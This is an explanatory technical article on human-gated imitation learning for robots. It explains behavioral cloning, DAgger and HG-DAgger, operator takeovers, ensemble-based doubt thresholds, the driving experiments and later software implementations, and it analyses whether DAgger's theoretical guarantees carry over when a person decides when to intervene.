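# Human-gated imitation learning in robots: when operators take over, and what the robot learns from it

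## Imitation learning, compounding errors and the question of who holds the controls

Human-gated imitation learning trains a robot by having a person, the operator, watch it work and take over the controls when they judge that it needs correcting. The robot runs a policy, a learned program that turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. The operator can take control at any moment (the takeover) and later give it back (the handback). What the operator does in between is an intervention, and engineers retrain the policy on records of these interventions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) named the practice in *HG-DAgger* and tried it on a driving task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used it at the company Physical Intelligence to help train robot arms that fold laundry and make espresso.

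Human-gated imitation learning is one kind of imitation learning, which Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, define broadly as any machine learning in which a teacher's knowledge trains a system that must make a sequence of decisions. It differs from reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In the interactive branch of imitation learning, the teacher stays on hand while the learner practices, to counter a weakness of the simpler, non-interactive approach.

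### Behavioral cloning and the drifting car

The simpler approach is behavioral cloning. A person performs the task, a computer stores what the sensors registered at each step together with the action the person chose, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy to those pairs. In the notation of Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, training minimizes

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | h, g)],

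where h is the history of observations, g the task, a the action the person took, and π_θ the policy with its adjustable parameters θ. In words, the policy should give high probability to whatever the person did. The average runs over the recorded demonstrations only. Nothing in the formula refers to the states the policy will reach once it is driving.

An early self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University had this problem. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a small neural network that learned to steer the van from a coarse camera image after about five minutes of copying a human driver. The driver kept to the middle of the road, as good drivers do, so the recordings contained no examples of the van steering back after it had strayed.

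Suppose the trained policy now steers a fraction of a degree too far to the left. After a second or so, the car is slightly off center, and the camera image differs a little from anything in the training data. This makes the policy's next action a little less reliable, so the car drifts further and the images differ even more. By the time the wheels reach the verge, the policy is in a situation that no demonstration covered. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it runs is called covariate shift. The resulting growth in error is called compounding error.

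Pomerleau generated the missing states artificially. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated the correction for each. This works when the ground is flat and the camera's position is known. It is much harder to compute what a robot arm's camera would show after the gripper has knocked over a cup, or how a person would then pick the cup up.

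In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) show that a cloned policy that errs with probability ε at each step in the expert's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. The bound grows with T² because the policy can slip at any of the T steps, and each slip can lead to mistakes on all the steps that follow. In a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy that always stayed in familiar states would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average, while the worst case is 10.

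Real tasks are not always that bad, but the pattern does appear in practice. The same researchers recorded a human expert playing a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, then trained a linear policy on those laps to steer from the screen image. The kart kept falling off the track. More laps from the expert did not help, because nearly all of them looked alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes.

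### DAgger, step by step

In that paper Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a cure, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The idea is to let the learner get into trouble and to collect the expert's answer there. One round goes like this:

1. Run the robot under a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the system executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
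2. Label every state the robot visited with the action the expert would take in it, whoever was in control at the time.
3. Add these labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and begin again with that policy.

In the first round β is usually 1, so the expert does all the driving and this is behavioral cloning. After that β shrinks, either gradually or straight to zero. In the second round the car drifts left as before, but now the expert labels every image along the drift with a command to steer right, so the next policy can learn from examples of recovery. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation.

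Each round used one lap of about 1,000 labeled images, and β was zero after the first round. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. Ross and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, DAgger's mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

The choice of β mattered less than one might expect, at least in the second game, Super Mario Bros. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each round, against 2,980 when it dropped straight to zero. Halving probably did slightly better because early policies left Mario stuck against an obstacle, filling the data with near copies of one state, and an occasional expert action freed him. Reducing β by only a tenth each round made learning clearly slower. But the expert in that game was a planning program with full access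 to the game's internal state, and unlike a person's, its answers were just as good whether or not the game carried them out.

### Why the procedure is awkward for people

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees, with a human pilot as the expert. After the first round, the policy flew the drone while the computer recorded the pilot's joystick commands without sending them to the drone. Pilots could easily tell which way to turn, but they had much more trouble judging how hard, since their commands didn't change the drone's path, and they often commanded too sharp a turn. Their commands also came late, because they had to react to the drone instead of carrying out their own plan. To help, the researchers drew a line on the video showing roughly where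 the joystick command would lead, and let pilots label the footage afterwards at a third of normal speed.

A policy that has to fly into the states its own mistakes lead to will eventually hit a tree, so pilots could take over or force an emergency landing. As a result, the data covered only the states the policy reached within the region the pilot considered safe. This safety measure was already a crude form of human gating.

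Labels that people give after the fact can differ from what they do when they are in control. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations given with a game controller succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 of the robot's own attempts, which the students labeled with a mouse on half-speed video. Five of the students also tried to reproduce their own controls through the labeling screen. Their labels correlated at 0.60 with the rotations they had commanded, but at only 0.22 with the forward and backward movements.

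This was a small pilot study, and poor labels may not be the only explanation. The robot's own attempts also took it into odd positions where the right correction was harder to learn. In simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger beat plain demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model, but the advantage disappeared with deep decision trees. The case for collecting data in the states the learner visits is therefore weaker when the learner is flexible and has plenty of data, and weaker still when a person must do the labeling.

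Raising β gives the person some control, but only on randomly chosen steps. If β is 0.5 and a car updates its steering ten times a second, a driver who turns the wheel to the right controls the car on about half of the steps, and the policy controls it on the rest. The steering seems to lag, so she turns harder, and the computer stores the exaggerated turn as the correct action. Kelly and colleagues point to aviation, where pilots who sense that they have lost some authority over an aircraft tend to overcorrect. For DAgger, they offer the lag as a hypothesis and did not measure it separately. A β close to 1 would largely remove the lag, but the driver would then do nearly all the driving, and the data would be close to that of behavioral cloning.

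### Who or what holds the gate

Kelly and colleagues proposed giving the operator long stretches of uninterrupted control, with the operator choosing when they begin and end. It helps to see this as a change of gate, the rule or person that decides at each step whether the policy or the operator controls the robot. The robot executes

g × (operator's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action),

where g is either 0 or 1. In DAgger a weighted coin toss sets g. In HG-DAgger the operator sets it, by taking the controls when the robot seems to be leaving safe territory. In robot-gated methods a rule running on the robot sets it, for instance when a state looks unfamiliar or risky, as in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), or when estimated progress on the task goes wrong, as in *Reward-DAgger* (2026).

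*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) analyzes a supervisor who can press an emergency stop but cannot take over. Pressing it ends the episode, and the learner collects no further reward. A press marks a place to avoid but provides no better action, so the learner still has to find one by reinforcement learning.

| Gate | Who decides | What the system records | What the person must do |
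|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (DAgger) | Chance, at every step | The expert's action in every visited state | Supply actions throughout, though only some or none take effect |
| Robot-gated | A rule on the robot, which asks for help and in many versions also ends it | The operator's actions after a request | Stay available and respond when asked |
| Human-gated | The operator | The operator's actions during interventions, and in some systems the autonomous stretches too | Watch continuously, take over, correct, hand back |
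| Emergency stop | The supervisor, or an automatic trigger | The robot's own attempt up to the stop, with no corrective action | Watch and press a button |

Human gating requires the most attention from the operator, but the operator also has more information when deciding whether to intervene. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) defines the human's criterion for stepping in using the state, the robot's action and the action the human would have chosen. The robot's rule for requesting help cannot use the human's action, because the human has not acted yet.

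The human and the robot can also share control during an intervention. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 0-or-1 gate with a sliding weight, and the robot executes a blend of the operator's action and its own. With experienced demonstrators on two real-world tasks, this beat HG-DAgger by 30 percentage points or more. With data from 14 novices, it did better than HG-DAgger in three of four conditions, but both methods improved the policy less than they had with experienced demonstrators.

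### Value functions, VLAs and action chunks

Newer systems combine human gating with components that the early driving experiments did not have, such as value functions. A value function estimates how much future success to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. The estimate for a particular action is called a Q-value. The value function of Amin and colleagues predicts how many steps remain until the task is done, so the value drops suddenly when the robot fumbles.

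A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and a text instruction to robot actions. Amin and colleagues' VLA can turn a request for an espresso into joint and gripper commands at 50 per second.

Many such policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute some or all of it before predicting again. The policies of Smith and colleagues predict 16 actions at a time and execute eight.

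Chunks also reduce compounding error in behavioral cloning, though researchers explain this differently. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes it to stability, since long enough chunks keep the learned policy from amplifying small disturbances if the physical system itself damps them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts more weight on timing, because an action predicted a few steps ahead is based on an earlier observation, from before the robot had drifted so far. Chunks have not made corrections redundant. Amin and colleagues' VLA uses chunks, and operators still step in to fix its large mistakes.

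### What the operator has to decide

Letting a person decide when to take over removes the random loss of control, but it also makes much of the algorithm depend on that person's judgment. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to intervene when progress had stalled. Their actions were only somewhat better than the ones the robot was about to take, with the higher Q-value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Amin and colleagues, who worked with expert operators, likewise describe intervening as disruptive and uneven in quality.

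A lack of intervention is harder to interpret than an intervention. An operator who leaves the controls alone may approve of what the robot is doing, be distracted, or be waiting to see whether it corrects itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that interactive methods usually train only on the interventions and ignore what the other steps could reveal about the policy.

Human gating also affects which states reach the training data. DAgger was designed to label every state the learner visits, whereas human gating provides labels only where a person chose to act. Teams differ on what to do with the remaining, autonomous stretches. Amin and colleagues may keep them along with the rest of the episode. Smith and colleagues kept them in simulation but dropped them on their real-world tasks, after finding that training on them made the policy worse.

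The operator also has to decide when to return control to the policy. If they return it immediately after a rescue, the robot is still close to the situation where the policy failed. If they wait until the task is nearly finished, the intervention becomes something like an ordinary demonstration, with the same covariate shift. DAgger avoids this decision because the next coin toss could return control to the policy, and an emergency stop avoids it by ending the episode.

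## The HG-DAgger algorithm and its driving experiments

To define the gate in HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues write the operator's judgment as a set of states, the permitted set P, in which the operator is content to leave the policy in control. A car in the middle of its lane with a clear road ahead is in P, and a car about to clip a parked one is not. The gate follows directly from the set:

g(x) = 0 if the state x is in P, and g(x) = 1 if it is not.

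The term comes from an earlier algorithm, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which shares two authors with HG-DAgger. There it meant the states in which a computed rule lets the policy act. In HG-DAgger a person replaces the rule, so engineers cannot write P down in advance and can only infer it from when the operator takes the wheel.

### The algorithm, line by line

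In round i, the gate combines operator and policy as before, except that the two act on different information:

π_i(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N,i(o),

where π_H is the human operator and π_N,i is the current policy (N for "novice"). The operator responds to x, the full state, and the policy to o, the observation it receives. The difference can be large. A driver sees the whole road, whereas the policy in these experiments received seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading, its speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distances to the next car in each lane.

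Only the operator's part of the drive goes into the training data:

D_i = {(o, π_H(x)) : g(x) = 1}.

The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Start the dataset D with ordinary demonstrations, train a first policy on them, and open an empty log.
2. Let the current policy drive while the operator watches.
3. At every time step when the operator has control, store the observation and the operator's action.
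4. At the moment of each takeover, also log the policy's "doubt", a measure of how uncertain it is.
5. After each drive, add the stored pairs to D.
6. After a set number of drives, train a new policy on all of D and begin the next round with it.
7. After the last round, calculate a risk threshold from the log and return it along with the final policy.

Suppose a car updates its controls ten times a second and drives for one minute. The driver takes over after 20 seconds and hands back control four seconds later. HG-DAgger stores 40 labeled observations and one doubt value, and nothing from the other 560 steps. DAgger would have collected labels for all 600 steps. The proof of DAgger's guarantee relies on those labels, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to HG-DAgger.

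Starting from demonstrations saves the operator effort. An untrained policy would take the car into places that even a half-competent policy would never visit, so the operator would spend the early rounds correcting mistakes that don't matter later.

The steps above depend only on who has control, not on P, so they still apply even though real drivers do not behave quite as the formula for g implies. A driver may let the car drift close to the verge before taking over, then keep the wheel until the car is back in the center of the lane. Under the formula, P would then include a car heading for the verge but exclude the same car on its way back to the center.

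### Doubt and the risk threshold

To measure doubt, Kelly and colleagues build the policy as an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. Where there is plenty of training data the networks tend to agree. In unfamiliar states nothing in the data pulls them together, and their outputs spread out. If C is the covariance matrix of those outputs for an observation o, then

doubt(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂.

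The diagonal of C holds the variance of each output. The policy here has two outputs, steering angle and speed, so doubt is the square root of (steering variance)² + (speed variance)². For example, if the variances are 0.03 and 0.04 in suitably scaled units, doubt is 0.05.

Now suppose the log from a whole training run contains eight takeovers, with these values in order:

0.21, 0.18, 0.16, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05.

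The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, here the last two of eight entries, so τ = 0.06. (The printed formula sums one more entry than it divides by, evidently by mistake.) The estimated permitted set contains every state with doubt of at most 0.06. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter because the late policies most resemble the finished one. The mean of all eight entries would be about 0.12, but most of those takeovers interrupted early, poorly trained policies.

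Using the average as the threshold is risky. In this example, the driver's last takeover came at a doubt of 0.05, which is below the average, so the estimated set includes a state in which the driver chose to take over. Something similar will happen with almost any log, since some entries usually fall below the mean. The log also contains no values from the autonomous stretches, so it can't be used to estimate how often doubt was just as high when the driver did not take over.

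The threshold fills a gap left by Menda and colleagues, whose rule requires the user to choose two limits. The policy acts only if its action is close enough to the expert's and the ensemble's variance is low enough. They use variance as a proxy for danger because they assume that experts avoid dangerous states, so states unlike the expert's are more likely to be close to failure. This is reasonable for driving, but variance can overstate or understate the danger. A harmless stretch of empty road may look unfamiliar, and a driver who habitually passes too close to parked cars will make a risky position look familiar.

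Kelly and colleagues use HG-DAgger's threshold to assess the finished policy, not to decide who drives during training. For future work, they propose letting it trigger a switch to a more conservative controller.

### What happened on the road and in the simulator

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road without hitting them or leaving the road. The cars stood about 30 meters apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The lanes were three meters wide and the cars were 1.5 meters wide.

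Behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels from a human driver. Each method then added 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because its policy by then seldom needed the human to take over. DAgger's β, the probability that the human's action took effect at a given step, began at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so it was still about 44% in the fifth round.

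In the simulator, Kelly and colleagues tested every intermediate policy on the same eight arrangements of obstacles and starting positions. HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy controlled more of the steps. This fits the researchers' suspicion that drivers gave worse labels as the car responded less to their input.

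Other explanations are possible. The DAgger baseline learned from a human while control switched at random between the human and the learned policy, so the comparison changes both which states the labels cover and how good the labels are. A scripted expert, whose labels do not lag, would have helped to separate the two effects. The schedule for β may also have hurt DAgger's performance, since β fell only slightly faster than in the Mario runs where Ross and colleagues saw slow learning.

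The learning curves are also plotted against the number of labels rather than time. If the operator has control for a fifth of the time, HG-DAgger needs 10,000 steps of supervised driving to collect 2,000 labels, while DAgger needs only 2,000. HG-DAgger learned more per label, but the curves do not show whether it learned more per hour of operator time.

Kelly and colleagues tested the doubt threshold in a separate simulation. They started the finished policy from states inside and outside the estimated permitted set, at similar speeds and headings. The policy collided about once every 1,650 meters when it started inside the set and about once every 130 meters when it started outside, a rate 12 times higher. Starting outside, it also left the road 20 times as often and stayed off for an average of 3.7 seconds instead of 1.6.

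Some of that contrast may come from the starting positions, which could be up to six meters from the median. If the median is the line between the lanes, the road ends three meters from it and some runs began off the road. Doubt would still have flagged those starts correctly, but detecting that a car has already left the road is easier than predicting that it will.

For policies trained on the real vehicle, the researchers also mapped doubt across the road and checked whether it was high where a car should not be, either off the road or inside another car. Across 40 random arrangements, the threshold from the takeover log was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. Raising it slightly marked dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it slightly marked safe areas as dangerous. This is better evidence for the threshold than the 12-fold difference, because it compares τ with alternatives.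 Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are only a rough guide to danger, since a car can be in free space and already unable to avoid a crash.

The vehicle tests used a full-size car on a real test area, but the road markings and the obstacles were simulated. One person gave the steering and pedal commands through a separate set of controls, and a safety driver sat in the car. The results cover five arrangements of obstacles:

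| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column is the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, applied here to steering angles.

The published rates imply that behavioral cloning and DAgger each drove about one kilometer, and HG-DAgger probably drove about as far. Over such a short distance, the difference between one collision and none means almost nothing, because a policy that averages one collision per kilometer has roughly a 37% chance of finishing any given kilometer without one. The same goes for DAgger's single road departure. Behavioral cloning's six departures look more like a real weakness, although several could have had the same cause. Kelly and colleagues take the vehicle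 results only as a sign that the method deserves more testing.

The simulated obstacles also limit the results, because a driver who knows that the parked cars are not there may take over later, or more calmly, than one who is about to hit a real car. HG-DAgger depends on that reaction, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which the operator cannot recognize danger and respond quickly. If a driver takes one second to react at five meters per second, the car travels more than its own length before the correction begins. Such a delay also changes what goes into the training data.

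### Confidence-Based Autonomy

The idea that a teacher should step in when the robot goes wrong is older than HG-DAgger. Kelly and colleagues consider Confidence-Based Autonomy the closest forerunner. In this method, from Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014), the robot asks for a demonstration when it is unsure, and the teacher corrects mistakes the robot has just made.

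The robot asks when its state is unusually far from everything in the demonstrations, by default more than three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbor. It also asks when the classifier that chooses its actions has low confidence. The software sets this confidence limit by averaging the classifier's confidence on the examples it gets wrong among those held back from training.

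Kelly and colleagues call the older method's threshold ad hoc, but they mention only its distance rule. Its confidence limit is quite similar to their own. Both limits average a measure of uncertainty over known failures, which are misclassified examples in the older method and takeovers in HG-DAgger. More importantly, HG-DAgger drops the robot's requests altogether. Kelly and colleagues argue that requests would switch control back and forth, much as DAgger's coin toss does.

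Chernova and Veloso tested the parts separately on a simulated highway. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 60 miles per hour among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Every version began with the same 300 demonstrations.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Time in contact with other cars, final test |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
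| The car, asking by one hand-set confidence limit | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The car, asking by limits calculated from data | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The car and the teacher together | 703 | 0% |

Corrections removed the last collisions. A teacher who picked demonstrations but could not correct mistakes had to give far more demonstrations, and the car still had some collisions. This supports HG-DAgger's use of corrections, but the car's requests for help, which HG-DAgger drops, were also useful. With corrections alone, the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. Corrections alone also required the teacher's constant attention, and the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could keep up.

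The simulator also paused whenever the car asked for help, so the teacher never had to take over a moving car on request. On a real road the car would still be moving, which strengthens Kelly and colleagues' case for leaving requests out. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, so the experiment did not test how other people would do.

The two methods also attach corrections to different moments. Confidence-Based Autonomy attaches the teacher's correction to the earlier state in which the car chose the wrong action. If the car gets too close to the one ahead, the teacher can in effect mark the moment when it should have changed lanes. In HG-DAgger, labels begin at the takeover, so the observation that led to the mistake gets none. Correcting an earlier choice is simple when there are only three actions, but harder with a robot arm. The Meituan Robotics Team's *Meituan-Robotics-0*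 (2026) describes a physical version in which the operator pauses the arm near failure, sends it back to an earlier recorded position, and demonstrates from there.

### What current software keeps and drops

HG-DAgger is now used mostly to train robot arms, often with VLAs. These newer uses have largely kept the human gate and the rule about labels. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), a release of the company's open-source robotics library, added a mode that is human-gated, although it is called "dagger". According to Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*, the software stores only the corrections by default, and an optional setting also keeps the autonomous stretches.

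Another training framework, RLinf, has separate instructions for DAgger and HG-DAgger. In RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, the expert is a trained model, which can label every step of the learner's behavior without human effort. In *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, the expert is a person operating a real arm, and RLinf stores only the expert's own steps. The configuration still includes a starting value and a decay rate for β, a DAgger parameter that Kelly and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use.

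The rule about labels is harder to apply when a model predicts actions in chunks. Kelly and colleagues could store one action per time step, but a training example for a vision-language-action model may need to contain the next 30 actions. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) runs at 30 steps per second and keeps a chunk only if a person controlled every step in it. It also discards the first few chunks after each takeover, because operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly then.

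Only 16 chunks fit inside an intervention of 45 steps (1.5 seconds) in the middle of an episode, or 11 if the software discards five. An intervention shorter than a second contributes nothing. Observations from the last second before the handback are not used as inputs, because any chunk starting there would run into the policy's own actions.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* adds a filter that ignores the highest-loss examples in each training batch, which are those the policy predicts worst. On inspection, the researchers had found a group of such examples, about 5 to 10% of samples. They note that a high loss does not prove the human action was wrong. A good correction that differs sharply from what the policy would have done could also produce a high loss, and the filter would then remove some of the most useful examples.

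Teams retrain the policy in different ways. The Meituan team adds each round's corrections to the full dataset and retrains from the same earlier checkpoint. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) collects data as HG-DAgger does, on a two-armed robot, but keeps fine-tuning one policy between rounds so that the operator quickly sees which mistakes remain. Training a fresh policy on all the data at the end usually worked better. On an industrial part-transport task with 20 trajectories, the fresh policy succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 75% for the continually fine-tuned policy and 58.3% for behavioral cloning.

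Their simulated results are less relevant to human gating because a trained policy stood in for the person, intervening whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. The term *HG-DAgger* also covers some looser arrangements. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), an annotator reviews failed episodes and marks the step where each began to go wrong, and a scripted expert supplies the correction. A person still chooses the moment but no longer has to notice the danger in time, which is the main difficulty in Kelly and colleagues' version.

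The doubt threshold has largely disappeared. Neither the algorithm of Wu and colleagues nor the procedure in *Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a doubt log. The options Hugging Face lists for its correction mode don't include an ensemble or a risk threshold, and neither do the settings in RLinf's HG-DAgger instructions. They still record who was in control, so engineers can tell when an operator took over but not how uncertain the policy was at that moment.

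The computation required is probably one reason. Several small networks that read seven numbers take little compute to train, but the policy in *Meituan-Robotics-0* starts from a model with about four billion parameters, and an ensemble would multiply the compute needed. Disagreement within an ensemble is also harder to interpret. Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly has one right action in each state, but there are often several good ways to pick up a shirt. Many current policies also generate their actions from random noise, so the same policy may produce a different action each time. A wide spread of proposed actions could then mean that the policy hasn't learned what to do, or that it has learned more than one way to do the task.

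## Whether DAgger's guarantees hold under human gating

DAgger's proof assumes labels for the states the learner visits, so it does not carry over directly to HG-DAgger.

### What DAgger guarantees

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each step a car spends outside its lane. J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, and π* is the expert's policy. The loss ℓ(s, π) is 1 if π chooses a different action from the expert in state s, and 0 otherwise.

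In this notation, the bound for behavioral cloning, with ε as the average loss in the states the expert visits, is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Now let ε be the average loss in the states that π itself visits. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The recoverability u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u to the cost, and only where the two disagree, which happens on Tε steps on average.

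If an expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of 3 (u = 3), a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand has an expected extra cost of at most 0.3. But if one wrong action can send a car off a bridge, every remaining step is a failure, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is why DAgger did no better than behavioral cloning in its driving simulator, where a trained network played the expert.

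The bound is only useful if the policy has a small loss in its own states, and those states change whenever the policy does. DAgger handles this as a problem in online learning, where a learner commits to a choice each round and only then finds out how good it was. The loss function for round i is

ℓ_i(π) = the average of ℓ(s, π) over all states s visited in round i.

A learning procedure is "no-regret" if its average loss over N rounds exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by an amount γ_N that shrinks to zero as N grows. DAgger trains on all the data so far, which is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. The 0-or-1 loss is not strongly convex, so the theorem uses a smoother loss that is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss.

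Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy. If each policy drives alone, the N policies have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in their own states, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. After roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives DAgger's main result for that policy:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

Human gating breaks the step that defines ℓ_i. ℓ_i is an average over every state visited in the round, so the learner can only calculate it if the expert has labeled all of those states, or at least a random sample of them.

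The proof also has to allow for β, the expert's share of the steps. Ross and colleagues show that mixing in the expert changes the distribution of states by at most 2Tβ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap, so the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T. For a one-minute drive, where T is 600 steps, the schedule that Kelly and colleagues used for DAgger would take 40 rounds to bring β that low, and they ran five. The theorem therefore guarantees little about the DAgger baseline in their experiments.

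Gao and colleagues add that the theorem does not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. With a few runs per round, the finite-sample version requires a number of rounds that grows with (uT)², although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis could reduce that number. Their kart needed only 15 rounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data a real system needs.

### What changes when a person holds the gate

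With g = 1 during interventions and g = 0 during autonomous stretches, DAgger's loss splits into two parts:

ℓ_i(π) = average of g·ℓ(s, π) + average of (1 − g)·ℓ(s, π).

HG-DAgger's corrections measure the loss only in states where g = 1. The initial demonstrations may cover some of the other states, but not necessarily all of them. A no-regret learner can therefore reduce its measured loss to zero and still make as many mistakes as before during the autonomous stretches. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which uses an automatic recovery controller instead of an operator, calls this kind of data collection a "region-restricted" form of DAgger.

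The states also come from a mixture of human and robot control. Engineers can phase out the expert in DAgger by lowering β, but in HG-DAgger the amount of human control depends on how often the operator steps in. The policy drives alone until the first takeover in an episode, so Ross and colleagues' argument still works with q, the probability of a takeover in an episode, in place of Tβ. The distribution of states visited in training then differs from the policy's own by at most 2q.

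If nine in ten episodes contain a takeover, the limit is 1.8 out of a possible 2, so it rules out almost nothing. If takeovers become rare, the two sets of states nearly match, but the operator then provides hardly any labels. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also warns that long interventions may take the robot far from where its policy would go, though it notes that human-gated methods tend to do well in experiments.

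The gate can drift between rounds, for example because the operator gets tired or comes to trust the robot. The regret bound still holds, because no-regret learning can cope with losses that change unpredictably, but the drift changes what the bound refers to. The average loss may be low because the policy handles the states the operator corrected in the first round, and the operator has since stopped correcting others that matter just as much.

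Finally, the operator who ended every dangerous excursion in training is no longer there after deployment. The policy must then recover on its own, and if it makes a mistake while recovering, it can reach states that never came up in training.

### A car that drifts out of its lane

Suppose a car's state consists of its distance from the lane center, in whole units, and whether it is heading outward or inward. At the center, the policy slips outward with probability 0.02 per step. Once the car is heading outward, the policy holds that heading because it has no example of correcting it. The operator takes over when the car is 3 units from the center, steers it back and returns control at the center.

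| State | Steps per cycle | Who is in control | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | About 50 | Policy | Initial demonstrations |
| Offset 1, heading outward | 1 | Policy | None |
| Offset 2, heading outward | 1 | Policy | None |
| Offset 3, heading outward | 1 | Operator | The takeover |
| Offset 2, heading inward | 1 | Operator | The rest of the intervention |
| Offset 1, heading inward | 1 | Operator | The rest of the intervention |

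A slip happens about once every 50 steps, so a full cycle takes about 55 steps. Two of those, or 3.6%, are in states that nobody labels. After 1,000 cycles, the operator has given 3,000 corrections, and the car has passed through the unlabeled states 2,000 times. Another 1,000 cycles would only add labels for the same three states. The policy can fit every correction perfectly and still do the wrong thing on 3.6% of its steps, on top of the slips themselves.

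The corrections do teach the policy to turn back at offset 3, but not to avoid drifting that far. When the policy drives alone, the car therefore weaves out to offset 3 and back about once every 55 steps.

DAgger would collect a label the first time the car reached offset 1, and the next policy would turn back there. An operator who takes over at offset 1 has the same effect. Every state the new policy visits then has a label, and the gap disappears.

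The gap exists only because the state includes heading. If the policy observed only the offset, the operator's trip back through offsets 2 and 1 would label exactly the missing states.

This is a worst case, since a neural network that has learned to turn back at offset 3 may well do the same at offset 2. But the network can also generalize wrongly. A driver returning to the center has to steer slightly outward just before reaching it, to line the car up with the lane. A network that gives too little weight to heading could also steer outward when the car is drifting away from the center.

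### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

One remedy is to label a random sample of the autonomous steps. If the driver took over at offset 1 in one cycle out of ten, 1,000 cycles would produce 100 labels there. More generally, if every autonomous step has a known chance of receiving a label, engineers can weight each label by one divided by that chance. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of DAgger's full loss. As long as takeovers also become rare, this restores a guarantee for DAgger's own objective, which is agreement with the expert in the states the policy visits. But someone has to label steps on which they were not in control, which HG-DAgger was designed to avoid.

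Liu and colleagues, who point out that earlier gating rules had no theory behind them, keep the gate but make it stricter. Their gate gives the expert control whenever the policy's action would cost more than the expert's by over p, assuming that the expert acts from then on. They prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + pT + δεT²,

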